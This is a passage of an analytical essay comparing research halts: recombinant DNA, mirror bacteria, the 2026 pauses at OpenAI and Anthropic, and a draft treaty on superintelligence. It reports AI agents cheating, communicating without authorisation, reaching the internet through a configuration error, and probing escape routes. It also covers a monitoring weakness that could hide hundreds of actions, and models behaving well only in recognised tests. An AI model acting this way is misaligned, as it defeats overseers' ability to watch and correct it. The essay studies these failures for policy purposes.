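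People who expect only one attempt can cite the same events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the early signs, which were there for weeks, and failed to act on others. OpenAI's first repair removed the messages but left the behaviour that had produced them. Everyone survived because the agents were neither able nor trying to take over the world, so the incident did not test a system that could. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

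Both views predict survivable failures in weaker systems, so the incident alone hardly favours either. It is evidence against the claims that developers would always notice such behaviour quickly and that AI systems would misbehave only in artificial tests.

OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. It used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitors for such behaviour. The monitors should now be better at catching what the agents did in July, but that doesn't show that they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. METR has called for investigations to also cover whether a developer's planned remedies would address the root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*,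 METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

One way to find out would be to apply the same corrections to a more capable model and have each side predict the result beforehand. For example, the corrections might lower the rate of unauthorised communication in the present model from 10 to 1 per cent. If the rate in the next model is also about 1 per cent, whether or not it recognises the test, the corrections have worked on that model too. If the rate is 1 per cent in tests the model recognises and 8 per cent elsewhere, the corrections have mostly taught it to behave well when it recognises a test.

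If corrections failed on the next model, that would be stronger evidence than if they worked. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that lessons carry over all the way to superintelligence and that they stop working once systems can hide their aims. On the first view, the corrections have a 95 per cent chance of working on the next model. On the second, they still have an 80 per cent chance, because that model probably cannot hide its aims yet. Success would raise the probability that lessons carry over all the way from 50 to 54 per cent, while failure would lower it to 20 per cent.

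A better test would use a system that had concealed forbidden behaviour from its developers until researchers exposed it by a method the system could not anticipate. The researchers could then try corrections developed on systems that misbehaved openly. The two views' predictions differ much more in that case, and the system might still be too weak for a failure to be irreversible.

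## How halts have been justified and ended

Scientists and companies have sometimes stopped work because they feared a harm that nobody had yet seen, as with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, mirror bacteria since 2024 and the most capable AI systems in 2026. Five questions help compare these halts: what harm people feared, why they could not test for it directly, what indirect evidence they had, what exactly they stopped, and what would end the halt.

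### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the viral genes to people.

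In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Testing the risk directly would have meant making the bacteria and seeing whether they caused the disease the signatories feared.

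Under the letter's terms, the halt would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. Work could therefore resume before anyone knew how dangerous it was, provided that the bacteria could not get out.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. They wanted both sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to pass on the inserted DNA outside the special conditions of the laboratory.

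A survival limit of one in 100 million was easier to check than Weinberg's reactor figure because bacteria are easy to grow in large numbers. By the rule of three, a tester needs to find no survivors among about 300 million cells, and a teaspoon of dense culture holds more than that. It was harder to establish whether the test conditions resembled those in a human gut or a sewer.

The guidelines covered only work that the NIH funded, so companies could ignore them. Some critics thought no guidelines could be enough. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life", and he objected to using a bacterium that lives inside people.

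### The polyoma experiments

Researchers at the NIH then tested something close to the worst case. They chose polyoma virus, which infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Blood tests can detect even a mild infection, and the virus is not known to cause disease in people. If bacteria carrying its DNA could infect any animal, mice were a good animal to test. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Israel, Chan and colleagues reported the results in *Molecular cloning of polyoma virus DNA in Escherichia coli* (1979).

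Mice did not become infected when they ate bacteria carrying polyoma virus DNA, or when they were injected with live bacteria carrying a single copy of it. Some mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the DNA joined end to end, though this material was far less infectious than polyoma itself. Putting the DNA into bacteria seemed to make it much less dangerous, at least for this virus.

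The large doses made the negative results more informative. Suppose 30 mice each eat a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 per cent on the chance that such a meal infects a mouse. But if each bacterium acts independently, the bound for one bacterium is 3 in 30 billion, or one in 10 billion. A laboratory worker who accidentally swallowed a thousand would face a risk below one in 10 million, if people were no more susceptible than mice.

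Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Recombinant DNA: Have Recent Experiments Assessed All the Risks?* (1979) that people were taking too much comfort from these experiments. The infections that did occur showed that recombinant material could sometimes carry a virus into an animal. The experiments also tested only for infection, and a worst-case test for one kind of harm may not test for another. They would not have detected a bacterium that settled in the gut and made a hormone or toxin, or one that provoked the immune system to attack the body's own proteins.

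Both criticisms seem fair, but the NIH had other evidence too. Volunteers had swallowed the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which died out within days. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that anyone was unlikely to turn that strain into an epidemic germ by accident. That year, biologists also discovered that animal genes are often interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to produce a working protein.

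The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, a few months before the main polyoma papers appeared, and loosened them much further in 1980. Scientists who wanted to get on with their work had pushed for this, so the change does not by itself show that the danger was imaginary. But the halt was useful because it gave researchers time to build weaker bacteria and better laboratories, which let them run an experiment that would have been reckless in 1974. If the signatories had insisted that nobody handle tumour-virus DNA until someone proved it safe, they would have ruled out the experiment that did most to answer their concerns.

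### The case against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Nearly all the proteins in living things are built from left-handed parts, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would reverse the handedness of all these molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*) that nobody should create mirror life. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The scientists feared that an escaped mirror bacterium could cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

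Their evidence was indirect. Immune defences recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes break down only molecules that fit them. Experiments show that individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, tend to resist breakdown and provoke little immune reaction. This helps a drug stay in the body longer, but it would be alarming in a germ. The viruses and predatory microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack mirror bacteria.

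Making a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is dangerous would create the danger. In the polyoma experiments, researchers used a virus dangerous to mice and kept the mice in cages, so an escape would have been bad but limited. A mirror bacterium has no comparable stand-in, because the fear is that it would affect almost every species at once. Keeping the experiment small would not help much either, because if a single escaped cell found enough food to double once a day, it would have about a trillion descendants after 40 days.

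Weakened bacteria helped to end the earlier halt, but a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium would provide little evidence of how a robust one would survive in the wild. Making it would also give people most of the know-how needed to make the robust one. Adamala and colleagues therefore opposed making even mirror organisms with built-in safeguards, unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

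### Doubts about mirror bacteria

The evidence is weakest on how a whole organism would behave. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, which might keep it from competing with ordinary bacteria. Infection also often requires a microbe's molecules to fit its host's. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), British scientific advisers said that the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. No one knows enough to support claims that it would certainly destroy all life on Earth.

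These doubts lower the probability of catastrophe, but they may not lower it enough to make a halt unjustified. Most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. A halt on the organism alone therefore gives up little, and by the *C*/(*C* + *H*) rule even a small probability of an enormous harm would justify it. The main losses would be a living mirror cell that might have made those molecules more cheaply, and whatever biologists could have learned about life by studying it.

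Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" about this, but finds that preventing it is proving difficult. Part of the difficulty is deciding how early in the research a ban should start. A ban on only the finished organism may come too late, since the last step could be short by then, but one that starts much earlier would restrict useful chemistry and have a much higher *C*.

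Scientists estimated in 2024 that a mirror organism was at least a decade away, so nobody yet has a factory or a career that depends on it. This avoids half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people can still stop the technology easily. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. Specialists also met at the National University of Singapore on 28 September. The Straits Times recommends global rules, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and continued freedom to work on useful mirror molecules.

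Researchers could still learn more without the organism, for example by studying how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules. If the cells responded strongly to many of them, the case for the halt would be weaker. But as with estimating a machine's reliability from its parts, the parts might behave differently together. "Compelling evidence" may therefore never arrive, in which case the halt would be permanent. That seems acceptable here because so little is lost.

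### OpenAI's pauses

AI companies had far more to lose when they paused in 2026. They stopped for days or weeks, mostly because of failures they had already seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model the company was using internally for long tasks. Its existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests, so the pause gave it time to learn from failure in the ordinary way.

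The pause after the Hugging Face break-in was larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes it to the break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level the company calls critical. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". Other research continued, and OpenAI let individual projects resume as it moved them to more secure systems.

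The smaller runs were a way to learn about the large one without starting it. Whether they could reveal enough depends on how closely a small run resembles a large one. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about the same question on a larger scale. OpenAI did not publish a result that would have kept the large run on hold. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August.

OpenAI was more specific about when to stop a run than about when to restart one. Under its new rules, if a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as Thiokol's engineers wanted before the *Challenger* launch, and a mistaken pause would do little harm. The company estimates that monitoring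 adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company reported the resumption on 23 October.

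OpenAI used the 11 days to test its defences by having AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the problems they found. The company said that the agents did not find a route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI could run these tests safely because an attempted escape under close supervision does little harm. The results are much stronger evidence about containment than about whether the next model will try to escape.

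Outsiders could not fully check the result. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

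### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its decision to pause now depends on its rivals' progress as well as its own safeguards. This has some justification, because halting achieves less if others carry on, but it means the company would be least likely to pause when the race was closest.

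The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that in August Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it had no need to slow down or pause as long as its safeguards held. Later that month, the company said it had suspended some cybersecurity tests and some high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorised actions. Report's *OpenAI ən güclü süni intellekt modellərinin təlimini müvəqqəti dayandırıb* (2026) ("OpenAI has temporarily halted the training of its most powerful AI models") adds that most of the training resumed once monitoring and isolation were stronger.

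On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay without citing any failure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than it had at the time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

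Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. He is right, but deciding to delay does not show how much six weeks of work will lower the danger, and Anthropic has given no figure that others could check.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint more sharply. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, so the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied. The blog concedes that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is decent evidence that the delay is real, but it does not help anyone judge whether January will be late enough.

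### A halt that could last decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could build it safely, "potentially decades" from now. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They rely on much the same indirect evidence as Yudkowsky and Soares, and point out that developers have not solved easier problems, such as stopping current models from lying to users.

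The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Countries would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models trained at that scale.

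Inspectors would look for chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban would take years or far more hardware.

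A fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. If researchers made training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the limit would match one nine times as large today. The draft therefore also restricts some research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to verify compliance. Research is much harder to check than a building full of chips, and restricting it makes *C* larger because scientists would lose some freedom to study a subject with many harmless uses.

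The longer halt also needs more countries to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses similar reasoning against Amodei, who calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause now and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible.

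They disagree mainly about what has to be learned. If the problem is a leaky test system, engineers can find the leaks in 11 days, but a few weeks will not be enough if nobody knows how to align a system that could defeat humanity. A short pause cannot then replace the long one, though it may still be worth having for its own purpose.

### Who decides that a halt is over

| Halt | What would end it | Who decides |
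|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists at Asilomar, then the NIH |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Better security and alignment | Anthropic |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | The ability to develop superintelligence safely | The coalition's governments |

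None of these conditions included a number, even in 1974. The recombinant DNA condition worked fairly well because the NIH later added measurable requirements, such as the one-in-100-million limit on surviving bacteria, and because critics could read the experiments and argue about them in public.

A condition is useful to the extent that safe technologies are more likely to meet it than dangerous ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that 90 per cent of safe technologies would pass some test but only 10 per cent of dangerous ones would. After a pass, the chance of danger is

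(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012.

A second independent test of the same quality would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous to about 0.14 per cent. But if dangerous technologies passed as often as safe ones, 90 per cent of the time, the chance would stay at 10 per cent and the halt would end without anyone having learned more about the danger. If no technology could pass, the halt would never end.

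A vague condition for ending a halt can be too easy or impossible to meet, depending on who applies it. "Until we are confident" is easy to meet for a company that is losing customers to a rival. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause set it back against competitors, and a setback like that gives a company a reason to be confident sooner. "Until it is safe" could be impossible to meet if whoever decides would be blamed for a disaster but not for a cure that came late.

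A company that paused over security could have set a stricter condition for resuming. Suppose its own team finds 20 flaws, and an outside team working separately finds 10, including 4 that the company's team also found. The outside team found a fifth of the company's 20, so its 10 are probably about a fifth of all the flaws, which suggests 50 in total. The two teams have found 26, leaving about 24. If all 10 of the outside team's flaws had already been on the company's list, the method would have estimated that few or none remained. The company could promise to resume only after a result like that. The method assumes that flaws are equally easy to find, so it underestimates the number of very obscure ones, which a capable model might be best at finding.

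Nobody can count the flaws in a theory of alignment this way, so the draft agreement would need another method, such as ending the halt in stages. Researchers would first predict in writing how models at the current limit on training would behave, including in tests that the models did not recognise as tests. The coalition could raise the limit to, say, 3 × 10²⁴ operations only if independent teams confirmed the predictions. A failed prediction would keep the limit where it was. Researchers could then justify larger experiments, as the biologists did with weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories. But each stage would be safe only if the next model was still too weak to cause an irreversible failure, and the coalition would have to judge that before training it.
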